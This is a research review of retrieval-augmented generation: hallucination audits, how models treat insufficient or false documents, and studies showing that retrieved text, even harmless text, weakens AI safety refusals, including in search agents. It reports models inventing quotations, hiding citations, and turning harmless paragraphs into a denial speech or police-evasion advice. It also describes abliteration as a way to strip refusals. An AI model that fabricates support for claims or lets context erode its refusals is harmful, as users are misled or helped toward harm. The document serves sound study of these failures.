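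| Right document misread | The text is relevant, but the model misreports it | Westlaw's tool presented a defendant's statement about the game *Second Life* as the court's own ruling | Gemini wrote that US tariffs applied to "fentanyl-related items", when its source described them as punishment for failing to stop trafficking |
| Unsupported addition | The model adds something that its documents do not contain | Westlaw's tool described a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist | Perplexity attributed an apparently invented quotation to Birmingham City Council |
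| Citation does not support the claim | The link leads to a real page that does not back the statement, which may still be true | Lexis+ AI described one legal doctrine and cited a case about another | ChatGPT gave detailed figures on Chinese exports, many of which appeared in neither of its two sources |

The groups overlap. For instance, an invented quotation with a link attached is both an unsupported addition and a bad citation. People outside the company that makes a product also have trouble telling which step failed. Magesh and colleagues could see which documents each legal tool retrieved, but not which passages the model received.

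The tools appear to have failed for different reasons. Poor retrieval contributed to an estimated 47% of Lexis+ AI's hallucinations but only 20% of Westlaw's. Reasoning errors contributed to an estimated 28% of Lexis+ AI's and 61% of Westlaw's. A better search engine would probably have helped Lexis+ AI more, because Westlaw's tool often had relevant documents and drew the wrong conclusion from them.

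Legal documents pose another problem because a text can be genuine and on the right subject but no longer be the law. Lexis+ AI, for example, described a rule on vehicle searches as valid and cited the case that overturned it. Westlaw's tool sometimes repeated points from overruled cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product was hiding citations to cases its own database marks as bad law. If so, it removed the clue that would have warned a lawyer not to rely on the statement.

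An operator can exclude some bad documents by choosing the corpus carefully. ChatEurope (2026), a news project by European media companies, limits its chatbot to vetted articles from its partners. After 16 months and almost 89,700 messages, the team reports that this works as long as the articles contain the answer. The chatbot was still more likely to retrieve articles from the wrong period when questions were vague. The team's first model was fast but left out details that were in the articles, so they replaced it with a slower, more capable one. This is the operators' own account and includes no error rate, but the problems it describes resemble those the outside audits found.

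### The missing comparison

A defender of RAG can reply that most of these audits don't isolate the effect of retrieval. The EBU and BBC, IFPG and Full Fact tested finished products, without running the same models with search switched off. An assistant that gets 20% of its news answers badly wrong with search might do far worse without it, especially on events after its training ended. In OpenAI's tests, described earlier, GPT-5 made fewer false claims with browsing on than with it off.

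This is a good reply to anyone who uses the audits to argue that retrieval is useless or harmful. The legal audit includes a model without documents, GPT-4, but the comparison is imperfect. The researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which may have led it to guess more often, and they couldn't give the commercial tools similar hidden instructions. They also didn't know exactly which models the tools used. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing those two is the closest the audit comes to testing retrieval itself.

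The audits are better evidence against some vendors' claim that retrieval has eliminated errors. Refuting that claim doesn't require a baseline. If a company says its citations are reliable, a list of citations that contradict the text is enough to show that they aren't.

It is harder to establish whether retrieval changes the *kind* of error. Some of these errors are new by definition, because a model without retrieval has no retrieved documents to misread. But a model without documents can also cite a real case for something the court never held. The legal audit's hallucination rate combines false answers with badly cited ones, so we can't tell from it whether bad citations became more common. To find out, researchers would have to sort one model's errors by type, with and without retrieval.

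The medical results come closer to the pattern the sceptics describe. GPT-4 with search had stopped inventing web addresses but still made claims its sources did not support. But in 2025 the EBU and BBC found made-up links from ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini, so search doesn't always remove even the most obvious kind of fabrication.

The sceptics also assume that readers are more likely to miss an error that carries a real citation. That is plausible, since such an error takes more work to find, but these audits graded answers and didn't test readers. The trial with law students suggests that trained people with time to check can manage the risk. Members of the public may check less. In a BBC survey published with the news audit, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately.

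For many users, the realistic alternative to a chatbot is an ordinary web search. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports on a test by NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. A reader who gives up a chatbot because of its errors could therefore end up with more false information, at least on propaganda that fact-checkers have already identified.

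## What models do when the retrieved text lacks the answer or is wrong

Most of the experiments that favour RAG gave the model a passage containing the answer, or at least a corpus in which the retriever could find one. In a commercial product, a user's question may fall outside the corpus, or the retriever may return a page that is on the right subject but wrong. Whether retrieval lowers a system's error rate depends on how often this happens and how the model responds.

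### The break-even condition

Suppose the retrieved documents contain enough information to answer a share s of the questions. Let e₁ be the model's error rate on those questions, e₂ its error rate on the rest, and e₀ its error rate on all the questions without retrieval. Retrieval lowers the error rate only if

s·e₁ + (1 − s)·e₂ < e₀

To take some invented numbers, imagine a model that answers 20% of questions wrongly without documents, 5% when its documents are sufficient, and 40% when they are not. If the documents are sufficient for 70% of the questions, the overall error rate is 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40% = 15.5%, so retrieval helps. If they are sufficient for only half, the rate is 22.5%, and users would get fewer wrong answers with retrieval switched off. The break-even point is

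s = (e₂ − e₀) / (e₂ − e₁) = 20/35 ≈ 0.57

The same product could therefore reduce errors at a company with thorough files and increase them at a company with incomplete ones. If different researchers tested it at each company, they would correctly reach opposite conclusions about the systems they tested.

A model that reliably declined to answer when its documents were insufficient would have an e₂ near zero. Retrieval would then lower its errors at any value of s, as long as e₁ was also below e₀.

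### Text that lacks the answer

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied how models behave with and without sufficient text, which they define as text that supports a plausible answer to the question. Two of the same researchers, Rashtchian and Juan (2025), give an example in their post *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*. The example is a question about which laboratory's room 404 gave the "Page Not Found" error its name. A passage that names CERN is sufficient, while one that only explains what a 404 error means is on topic but insufficient.

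The text must also include every fact needed to infer the answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to establish which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took a train from Paris to Marseille.

Human annotators labelled 115 pairs of questions and texts by this definition. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given written criteria and one worked example, matched their labels 93% of the time, so Joren and colleagues used it to label larger test sets. The texts were insufficient for 55.4% of their sample from Musique, whose questions require combining two to four facts. On FreshQA, where people had chosen web pages to support the answers, the texts were insufficient for 22.6%. In the invented example above, retrieval would increase errors if 55.4% of the texts were insufficient and reduce them if 22.6% were.

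The 115 hand-labelled pairs show how five models of 2024 behaved:

| Model | Sufficient text: correct | Declined | Wrong | Insufficient text: correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7% | 11.1% | 3.2% | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% |
| GPT-4o | 82.5% | 4.8% | 12.7% | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1% | 1.6% | 14.3% | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 77.8% | 4.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% |
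| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4% | 3.2% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% |

All five models declined at least half of the questions they had too little information to answer, but guessed wrongly on 15% to 40% of them. The sample is small (63 questions with sufficient text and 52 without), so each answer is worth up to two percentage points. Even so, the gap for Claude is large, with two wrong answers when the text was sufficient and 19 when it wasn't. A better retriever would have removed most of Claude's errors but few of GPT-4o's, although it would have given GPT-4o many more correct answers.

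Adding documents also made the models decline less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text at all makes a model more confident, though they did not test this explanation.

Gemini declined every question when it had no documents, so it made no errors. That made e₀ zero, and no retriever could meet the break-even condition. Retrieval that adds errors can still be worthwhile if it also adds enough correct answers.

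For some models, the errors that retrieval adds are hard to justify. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma answered 10.2% of questions wrongly without documents and 66.1% with insufficient ones. Even if it erred on only 5% of questions when the documents were sufficient, the retriever would have to find sufficient documents for more than 91% of questions just to match the error rate without retrieval.

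Mistral 7B shows the opposite pattern because it guessed freely without documents. On Musique, retrieval lowered its share of wrong answers from 63.6% to 59.4% and raised its share of correct ones from 6.6% to 28.8%. On HotpotQA, another test that often requires several facts, wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2%. Poor documents do less harm to a model that would have guessed anyway than to one that would have declined to answer.

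An operator could tell the system to decline whenever the text is insufficient, but this would lose many correct answers. On the larger tests, the best models answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the text supplied part of it. One question was who first voiced the character in the series that includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text described this as a video game and named Walt Disney as a voice of Mickey Mouse, but left out that the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series, which a model could easily infer.

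Unhelpful text seems to do little harm when the model can work out the answer without it. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models 1,000 questions, with and without related text that did not help answer them. GPT-5.5 scored 96.0% without the text and 96.1% with it, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96.0% both times. These models are newer than the ones Joren and colleagues tested, and the questions were easier for them, so either could explain the difference in results. We also can't learn much from this test about whether a current model will decline to answer when it doesn't know.

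### Three products and 18 missing answers

In an August 2026 test, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) gave three commercial RAG products the same corpus of 1,000 documents, one for each of 1,000 short factual questions. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the products.

A check of the corpus showed that 18 documents did not state the answer to their question. This was unplanned, but the 18 questions were kept to test whether each product would decline to answer. Each product was asked each of these questions three times, for 54 trials per product.

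| Product and model | Answered anyway | Answered wrongly | Declined, all questions | Correct, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 of 54 (16.7%) | 3 of 54 | 11.1% | 86.6% |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 | 12 of 54 (22.2%) | 6 of 54 | 3.3% | 94.8% |
| Google, Gemini 3 Flash | 53 of 54 (98.1%) | 20 of 54 | 0.2% | 96.8% |

The Gemini product almost never declined to answer, although its instructions were to decline when the documents lacked the answer. It got most of the 54 trials right from parametric knowledge. That works for public facts, but a model has no such knowledge of a company's private contracts. Do Rosario and colleagues did not test that case, but they expect that the product would invent answers.

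The researchers' employer has an interest in the result, but they published their logs and don't claim a clear win. CustomGPT.ai's product answered three of the 18 questions and OpenAI's answered four, a difference too small to separate them. OpenAI's product came first on the main score, which penalises wrong answers. CustomGPT.ai's product declined many questions that the corpus could answer. The prompts were also unequal, because only the other two products received an instruction to decline.

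Do Rosario and colleagues conclude that the risk of hallucination in these products comes mainly from their policy on whether to answer when the documents offer little support. This is plausible if a hallucination is any answer that the corpus does not support, even a true one, but it is incorrect if only false answers count. Gemini gave 90 false answers in 3,000 trials, and 70 of them were to questions that the corpus covered. Of CustomGPT.ai's 67 false answers, 64 were to covered questions. Nearly all of these errors came with retrieved sources attached.

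That balance depends on how complete the corpus is. The 18 questions were only 1.8% of the total. If the corpus lacked more than about 6% of the answers, those gaps would cause most of Gemini's false answers, assuming the same error rates. Many company archives probably lack more than that.

The test also doesn't isolate the effect of the policy, because the products used different models and retrievers. When CustomGPT.ai's product declined a question that the corpus covered, its search had usually returned no sources, whereas the Gemini product almost always had some text to work with. Joren and colleagues suspect that having any text makes a model less likely to decline. If so, the retriever could account for part of the difference.

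For OpenAI's product, retrieval seems to reduce errors even when the answer is missing. The product answered wrongly in 11% of the trials where its documents lacked the answer, while the same model without documents answered about 56% of all the questions wrongly, so e₂ was below e₀ in the break-even condition. Eighteen questions are too few for a precise estimate, but this suggests that a system can avoid much of the harm from an incomplete corpus if it declines to answer often enough.

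### Documents that are wrong

A passage can be sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition and still be false. In May 2024, Google's AI search summaries included advice to add glue to pizza sauce and eat a rock a day. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, note that both answers were faithful to the retrieved pages, which were a joke on a forum and a satirical article.

In 2024, Xie and colleagues showed that large models readily accept a false passage when it is coherent and convincing. Researchers had first thought that models would resist false passages. According to *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), Longpre and colleagues swapped the names in passages in 2021 and found that models tended to keep the answer they had learned in training. Xie and colleagues showed that this resistance was due to the crude swaps.

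In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often this happens. They wrote 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, and paired each one with a page that contained the answer. Then they changed the answer on the page by varying amounts. They compared a model's answers with and without the page to find cases where the model knew the right answer but the page was wrong.

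When its own answer was correct but the retrieved page's was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the page's answer 60.8% of the time, kept its own 32.7% of the time, and gave some other answer in the remaining cases. Claude Opus adopted the wrong answer least often of the six models, at 31.3%. The other four did so between 40.1% and 62.6% of the time.

Relying on retrieved documents can improve a model's accuracy. GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions correctly without a document and 94.1% with a correct one. On recent news, its score rose from 8.8% to 97.1%. When its own answer was wrong and the document was right, it switched to the document's answer 90.3% of the time. A model that ignored its documents would never be misled by a false one, but it would also lose all of these corrections.

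Models were less likely to follow a retrieved page when they were more confident in their own answers. Wu and colleagues measured confidence as the probability a model gave its answer before seeing the page. Each ten-point rise in that probability reduced the chance that the model followed the page by one to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject. At those rates, a model that was 90% confident would follow the page only four to 18 points less often than one that was 50% confident, so confidence offers limited protection against errors in the page.

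Models rejected large errors in the retrieved text more easily than small ones. One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a retrieved page. It kept that answer when the page listed 3 mg or 300 mg, but switched to 45 mg when the page listed 45 mg. A doctor would probably notice a tenfold overdose too, so the errors the model accepts may also be the ones people are most likely to miss.

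The prompt and the number of retrieved documents both affected the results. GPT-4 followed the page less often when its prompt let it use its own judgement than when the prompt demanded strict adherence. Adding four related documents lowered GPT-4o's rate of adopting the wrong answer from 58.2% to 38.3%. But when the original page was correct, the extra documents caused mistakes, lowering Claude Opus's accuracy from 93.9% to 84.3%.

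### Newer models

Wu and colleagues tested models from 2024 and deliberately used far more false pages than a normal search would return. In more recent tests, better models reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. They chose 86 questions in health, economics and psychology that every model could answer correctly at least 80% of the time. For each question, another language model wrote a document arguing for the most plausible wrong answer.

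In multiple-choice tests, the models usually adopted the document's answer. They did so less often on FaithEval, an earlier test whose documents were more obviously false. GPT and Claude kept their own answers more often than Gemini and the two open models. The psychology documents misled the models most.

The models pointed out the conflict in only about a third of their answers, and they were much more likely to keep the correct answer when they did. Gemini and the open models sometimes noted the conflict in their private reasoning but left it out of the reply.

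Luo and colleagues also asked the models to write material based on the false documents, from notes for a personal blog to an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually wrote the material, and corrected the false claim more often than the other models did. Claude Sonnet 5 more often refused to write the high-stakes material. Correcting the claim or refusing would be better than repeating it without comment, but a user who needs a leaflet would presumably prefer the correction.

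Sun and colleagues found lower rates when they added a misleading hint to each question and counted how often a model switched from a right answer to a wrong one. GPT-5.5 switched on 10.5% of the questions it could otherwise answer, Claude Opus 4.8 on 12.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 12.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 switched on 24.6%, although it scored slightly higher than Opus 4.8 without hints. A model's accuracy on ordinary questions is therefore a poor predictor of how well it handles misleading hints.

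The two tests differ in ways that could explain the gap. Many of Sun and colleagues' questions involve maths or reasoning, so a model can check the hint by solving the problem again, which it can't do for a memorised fact. Only some of the hints imitated retrieved documents; others imitated forum replies, lecture notes or answer keys. Luo and colleagues' documents were also longer arguments for answers chosen to be believable. Neither test shows how often models repeat false documents in everyday use, because that depends on how often retrievers find them.

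### How far to trust the corpus

Pham Van and Tran argue that no fixed rule for choosing between the document and the model can work everywhere. Let π be the share of answers in the documents that are right. If a rule scores S(1) when the documents are right and S(0) when they are wrong, its average score is

S(π) = π·S(1) + (1 − π)·S(0)

This has the same form as the break-even condition, with wrong documents in place of insufficient ones. A rule that always follows the documents does well when π is high and badly when it is low, while one that always follows the model does badly whenever the documents contain facts the model lacks.

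One study kept each question the same and changed only the facts supplied with it. A correct answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost one, and declining scored zero. With Qwen3.5, methods that favoured the supplied facts scored between 64 and 72 out of 100 when the facts were right and between −57 and −74 when they were wrong. At those scores, a system that declined every question would score higher once about half of the documents were wrong.

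The models rarely kept a correct answer when the supplied facts contradicted it. Qwen3.5 did so in 8.2% of cases and Llama 3.1 8B in 12.0%. But Llama gave a wrong answer in only about 20% of cases and declined to answer in the rest. Llama declined more often in such conflicts than the models in *ClashEval* did, which is safer than giving a wrong answer.

When a model's own answer disagrees with the document, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. This limits any method that makes the model more careful whenever the two disagree. AdaCAD, an existing method, relies more heavily on the documents as the disagreement grows. It raised Llama's rate of wrong answers on questions Llama could answer correctly by itself from about 20% to 70% when the supplied facts were wrong. It also produced the highest score of any method when the facts were right.

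Pham Van and Tran conclude that a system needs an estimate of how reliable its documents usually are, as well as evidence about the particular question. When they gave their system the true value of this reliability, π, it beat the best existing method at every mix of right and wrong documents, by up to 26 points. Real operators don't know the true value. A hospital could reasonably assume that its reviewed guidelines are nearly always right, but choosing a figure for the open web is much harder.

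Estimates of how often web documents contradict each other vary widely. *ConflictScore* (2026) cites a finding that 25% of open-domain questions retrieve contradictory evidence, even when the question is unambiguous. Pham Van and Tran cite 57% for web queries. Neither figure gives π, since documents can agree on something false.

### Rewording the question

The value of s in the break-even condition can change with the wording of the questions, so it isn't a fixed property of the system. In the earlier moon example, a retriever that matched words would have found the right sentence if the user had asked about "the first lunar landing" instead of "the moon".

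In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) paraphrased the questions in two Wikipedia-based tests and recorded which documents the retriever found and which answers 16 models chose. They counted a model as consistent on a question if two randomly chosen wordings would produce the same answer at least 80% of the time.

Retrieval increased the number of questions that the models answered correctly and consistently. But with retrieval, a model's answers to many questions it had always answered wrongly began to vary with the wording. The retriever was also much more likely to return different documents for different versions of these questions. Ganesh and colleagues conclude that retrieval had introduced a new source of inconsistency.

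Models can also be inconsistent without retrieval. When Ganesh and colleagues shuffled the answer options in a medical test, Llama 2 13B changed its answers to about 60% of the questions, although its overall accuracy stayed near 35%. The answers individual users see can therefore vary a lot even when the average score is stable.

A varying answer may not be worse than a consistent error. Someone who asks twice and gets different answers has a reason to check, whereas a repeated error looks like confirmation. But most people ask only once, and a user who wants a particular answer could keep rewording the question until the system gives it.

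Ganesh and colleagues tested old, fairly small models and retrieved documents with BM25, which depends on exact words. A dense retriever should handle synonyms better, but they did not test one. They also did not check that every automatic paraphrase kept its original meaning, so some changes in the documents and answers may have been appropriate because the question had changed.

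## The case that retrieval weakens refusals even when the documents are harmless

In April 2025, An and colleagues at Bloomberg published a large test using questions that a model should decline, whereas the reliability tests used questions that a model should try to answer. Most of the models they tested gave more unsafe answers when they received paragraphs from Wikipedia, and most of the unsafe answers came with paragraphs that contained nothing harmful. These results contradict the conventional view that a trusted corpus makes a model safer.

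### Eleven models and 5,592 harmful questions

An and colleagues took 5,592 harmful questions from nine public datasets. Each question fell into one of 16 risk categories, ranging from malware and physical harm to political campaigning and tailored financial advice, adapted from OpenAI's usage policy. They assumed a model should answer none of the questions, with or without documents.

The researchers put each question to 11 models from 2023 and 2024 in three settings. In the first, the model had no documents. In the second, it had to answer only from the five Wikipedia paragraphs that BM25 ranked highest. In the third, it received the same paragraphs but could also use its own knowledge. Llama Guard 2, a Meta classifier that detects unsafe text, then labelled every answer.

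The table below gives each model's unsafe-response rate without documents and with instructions to use only the documents. A set of five paragraphs counts as "harmful documents" if at least one paragraph contained a harmful answer to the question, as happened in 5.3% of sets. The overall rate is the average of the last two columns, weighted by how often each kind of set occurred.

| Model | No documents | With documents, overall | With harmless documents | With harmful documents |
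|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 3.4% | 2.9% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.5% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.8% | 8.4% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.3% | 8.8% | 7.8% | 26.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 9.2% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 12.8% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 3.5% | 13.7% | 11.7% | 49.2% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 8.7% | 22.0% | 19.9% | 60.3% |
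| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 37.1% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr 7B | 38.5% | 38.8% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Eight of the 11 models became much less safe. Llama 3 8B's rate of unsafe responses rose about thirtyfold, and GPT-4o's more than tripled. Claude's also tripled but remained very low. Zephyr's hardly changed, probably because the model already refused few unsafe requests. Its developers had fine-tuned it from Mistral in a way that removed the safety alignment. Gemma appeared to become slightly safer, but An and colleagues think this is misleading, for reasons explained below.

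The models' safety ranking stayed mostly the same with retrieval, and An and colleagues conclude that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. Safety without retrieval is a reasonable guide to the overall ranking, but a poor guide to which of the top models will be safest with retrieval. Without documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B all gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time. With documents, the two Llama models gave them about nine times as often as Claude.

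As noted earlier, the prompts with and without documents give different instructions, which could themselves explain the unsafe answers. The setting that let models use their own knowledge partly tests this. Relaxing the order to use only the documents made almost no difference to the results, which suggests that the order didn't cause the unsafe answers. But both the strict and relaxed prompts still told the model to work from documents, so the experiment doesn't completely separate the effect of the instruction from the effect of the text.

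### New kinds of unsafe answer

Llama 3 8B gave unsafe answers in seven of the 16 categories without documents and in all 16 with them. Without documents, its worst categories were unlicensed legal advice, malware and tailored financial advice. Adding documents markedly increased unsafe answers in areas where the model had seemed safe, such as misinformation, adult content and political campaigning.

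The number of categories depends partly on the total number of unsafe answers. A rate of 0.3% means only about 17 unsafe answers, which could hardly have covered all 16 categories, while a rate of 9.2% means more than 500. The differences between models are more informative. The models all received the same paragraphs for each question, but their rates rose in different categories. If they were simply repeating harmful text from Wikipedia, the increases should have been concentrated in the same categories.

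How alarming the results are also depends on what counts as unsafe. Here it means any answer that breaks a policy covering political campaigning and personalised financial advice as well as malware. An and colleagues acknowledge that answering legal questions from a corpus of statutes may be acceptable. The 9.2% is therefore not the share of questions for which Llama 3 8B supplied dangerous instructions.

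Llama Guard 2 makes mistakes too. It agreed with the HarmBench project's judge model on 85% of the answers. It must rarely flag plain refusals, since it flagged only 0.3% of Llama 3 8B's answers without documents. But a model with documents writes longer answers about sensitive subjects, and Llama Guard 2 might flag some of these just because of the topic.

### Harmful paragraphs explain only part of the increase

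Harmful paragraphs made an unsafe answer much more likely, but the retriever rarely found them. Most concerned malware, because Wikipedia has articles about famous examples. For Llama 3 8B, the overall rate works out as

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 7.48% + 1.67% ≈ 9.2%

Sets of harmless paragraphs therefore account for 81.8% of the unsafe answers (7.48 of every 9.15). About 5,296 questions had harmless paragraphs and produced about 418 unsafe answers, while the other 296 questions produced about 93.

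Deleting every harmful paragraph would therefore help little. If Llama 3 8B then responded to the affected questions as it does to the rest, its rate would fall from 9.2% to 7.9%, still 26 times its rate without retrieval. The comparison between 7.9% and 31.5% may also exaggerate the effect of harmful text, because a model could be more willing to answer some questions, such as those about malware, with or without it.

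The calculation depends on whether An and colleagues labelled the paragraphs correctly. Llama Guard 2 often flagged harmless paragraphs, so they counted a paragraph as harmful only if Llama 3 70B agreed, and then checked the flagged ones by hand. This removes false alarms, but any harmful paragraph that either model missed went into the harmless group and inflated the 7.9%.

The misses would have to be very common to explain the result, though. Suppose that truly harmless paragraphs had no effect, so that Llama 3 8B's rate with them was still 0.3%, and that its rate with harmful ones was 31.5%. To reach 9.2% overall, the share of sets containing a harmful paragraph would have to be

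(9.2 − 0.3) / (31.5 − 0.3) ≈ 0.285

This is more than five times the share that An and colleagues found. The share would have to be higher still if the overlooked paragraphs were less explicit and so had less influence. An and colleagues also checked a sample of the labels and thought the method worked well, so errors on this scale are unlikely.

In later work with different models and documents, Indira Saravanan and Fraser found that harmless text on the subject made some models less safe but not others, while Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, found that even web pages warning against a harmful act could make models more likely to help with it.

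### How a harmless paragraph can lead to an unsafe answer

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers that came with harmless paragraphs, and they noticed two patterns.

Sometimes the model used harmless information in a harmful way. One retrieved text explained why people deny climate change and how to answer them, and the model used it to write a misleading speech promoting denial. Another described how police track vehicles by GPS, and the model turned this into advice for a driver on evading them. A reviewer who screened these texts beforehand would have had no reason to remove either.

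In other cases, the model added harmful details that were not in any of the paragraphs. It had learned them in training, but declined to state them without retrieval. Lewis and colleagues' early system similarly drew on its training to complete the titles of Hemingway's novels.

An and colleagues suspect that a model with relevant documents gives more weight to being helpful and less to safety. With the documents added, the request no longer resembles those in the model's safety training, and the documents may make the subject seem acceptable. Once the model starts to respond, it uses whatever information it has. This explanation is plausible, but it is still a hypothesis, and they recommend testing it through research on the model's internal processing.

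One test measured how closely the models stuck to their documents when the questions were harmless. The models got 445 ordinary factual questions, each with five random, irrelevant paragraphs, and were told to use only those paragraphs. A model that followed this instruction would have answered none of the questions, and any correct answer must have come from memory. Phi-3 Medium answered 28.8% correctly and Llama 2 70B 21.1%, which shows that some models do not reliably follow the instruction.

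Llama 3 8B answered 0.3% of these questions correctly, yet An and colleagues observed that even such models may add their own knowledge to unsafe answers. Perhaps relevant paragraphs encourage this and random ones don't. The type of question could also matter, because a paragraph either names the person a factual question asks about or doesn't, whereas a request for a speech or a guide leaves many gaps for the model to fill.

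A system that enforced faithfulness to the documents would block harmful additions from the model's parametric knowledge, along with many ordinary hallucinations, but it might not stop the model from rearranging harmless facts into harmful advice. An and colleagues don't report how many unsafe answers fit each pattern, so we can't tell how much of the problem better faithfulness would solve.

Operators cannot avoid the problem by retrieving less text, either. An and colleagues varied the number of retrieved paragraphs, almost all of them harmless, and found that a single paragraph significantly changed the models' behaviour. Adding more made unsafe answers more likely.

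### Why Gemma only looked safe

Gemma 7B appears to be an exception, since its unsafe-response rate was 3.4% without documents and 2.9% with them. To find out why, An and colleagues gave the models the same 445 factual questions, along with paragraphs that always contained the answer. The other ten models answered between 63.6% and 77.8% of the questions correctly and declined fewer than 5%. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and declined 22.2%, often responding that the documents had no relevant information.

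Gemma probably declined more than 22.2% of the harmful questions for lack of information, since the retrieved paragraphs usually didn't contain the answer. When they did, its rate of unsafe responses rose to 15.9%, which suggests that it had avoided some unsafe responses because it lacked useful information. But An and colleagues did not sort Gemma's refusals by reason, so it may also have refused many of the questions because they were harmful.

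If this explanation is right, a developer who improved Gemma's ability to read documents could make it less safe without changing its safety training. A low unsafe-response rate would also be hard to interpret unless the tester checked whether the model could answer harmless questions from the same kind of documents.

An and colleagues tested a narrow range of systems, using one retriever, BM25, and one corpus. They also left out models trained specifically for RAG, such as Cohere's Command R, whose developers may have included documents in the safety training. All 11 models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about products in use today.

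### Agents that search for themselves

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) extended the question to search agents in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*. They tested GPT-4o-mini and four open models: Qwen2.5 3B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 3 4B and Mistral 7B v0.3. They ran each model without retrieval and as three agents, one that searched Wikipedia and two that searched the web using different software (Agno and AutoGen).

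Yu and colleagues also tested "uncensored" versions of the four open models without retrieval, which gave them a reference point for how a model behaves when someone deliberately disables its refusals. Other developers had made these versions by abliteration, which finds a pattern inside the model associated with refusing and removes it from the weights.

The harmful requests came from XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts on subjects such as violence and fraud, and SafeArena, which has 250 harmful tasks designed for web agents. The tests for social bias used a modified version of BBQ with 538 questions about stereotypes, and 424 requests from the discrimination category of AIR-Bench. A judge model, Prometheus, labeled each response as an appropriate refusal or not and scored it from 1 to 5 for bias or safety, where 5 is best. Human experts checked 50 examples in each category and largely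 agreed with its judgments.

Retrieval did improve the agents' answers to ordinary questions, so an operator would have a good reason to switch it on. With Wikipedia, Llama's average score on questions about encyclopaedic facts rose from 2.15 to 2.95 out of 5. On general web questions, its score rose from 3.30 to 3.59 with one web agent and to 3.68 with the other.

But each of the three agents also refused less often than the same model without retrieval, for all five models and on all four sets of questions. On XSTest, the average refusal rate fell from 97% to between 78% and 83%, depending on the agent. On SafeArena, it fell from 84% to between 60% and 63%. These figures exclude the versions with extra safety prompts, which Yu and colleagues tested separately.

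A model can fail to refuse a prompt and still give a safe answer. Llama refused 98% of the XSTest prompts without retrieval and 86% to 88% as an agent, but its average safety score fell only from 4.96 to between 4.81 and 4.88. Most of the answers that replaced its refusals must have been fairly mild. Qwen's score fell further, from 4.91 to as low as 4.14.

Yu and colleagues' data only weakly support their claim that safety declines as access broadens from Wikipedia to the open web. Of the two agents built with the same software, the web agent refused less than the Wikipedia agent in 12 of 20 cases and more in seven. Many of these differences are smaller than the margins of error. The difference between no retrieval and some retrieval was much larger and more consistent.

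### Agents and "uncensored" models

Yu and colleagues claim in their summary that agents built on aligned models "often behave more unsafely than uncensored models without retrieval". The table gives refusal rates for one test of bias and one of harmful requests.

| Test and model | Aligned model | "Uncensored" model | Wikipedia agent | Web agent (Agno) | Web agent (AutoGen) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
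| BBQ, Qwen | 90% | 13% | 79% | 58% | 79% |
| BBQ, Llama | 80% | 74% | 50% | 46% | 45% |
| BBQ, Gemma | 96% | 75% | 52% | 53% | 46% |
| BBQ, Mistral | 95% | 93% | 84% | 78% | 83% |
| SafeArena, Qwen | 90% | 10% | 62% | 67% | 72% |
| SafeArena, Llama | 82% | 58% | 65% | 62% | 61% |
| SafeArena, Gemma | 88% | 24% | 63% | 61% | 57% |
| SafeArena, Mistral | 86% | 46% | 57% | 57% | 47% |

The four tests include 48 comparisons between an agent and the uncensored version of its model. The agent refused no more often than the uncensored model in 14 of them, all from the two tests of bias. On harmful requests, every agent refused at least slightly more often than the uncensored model, but some differences were small. For Mistral's AutoGen agent on SafeArena, the difference was well within the margin of error. Qwen's agents refused far more often than the uncensored Qwen on every test.

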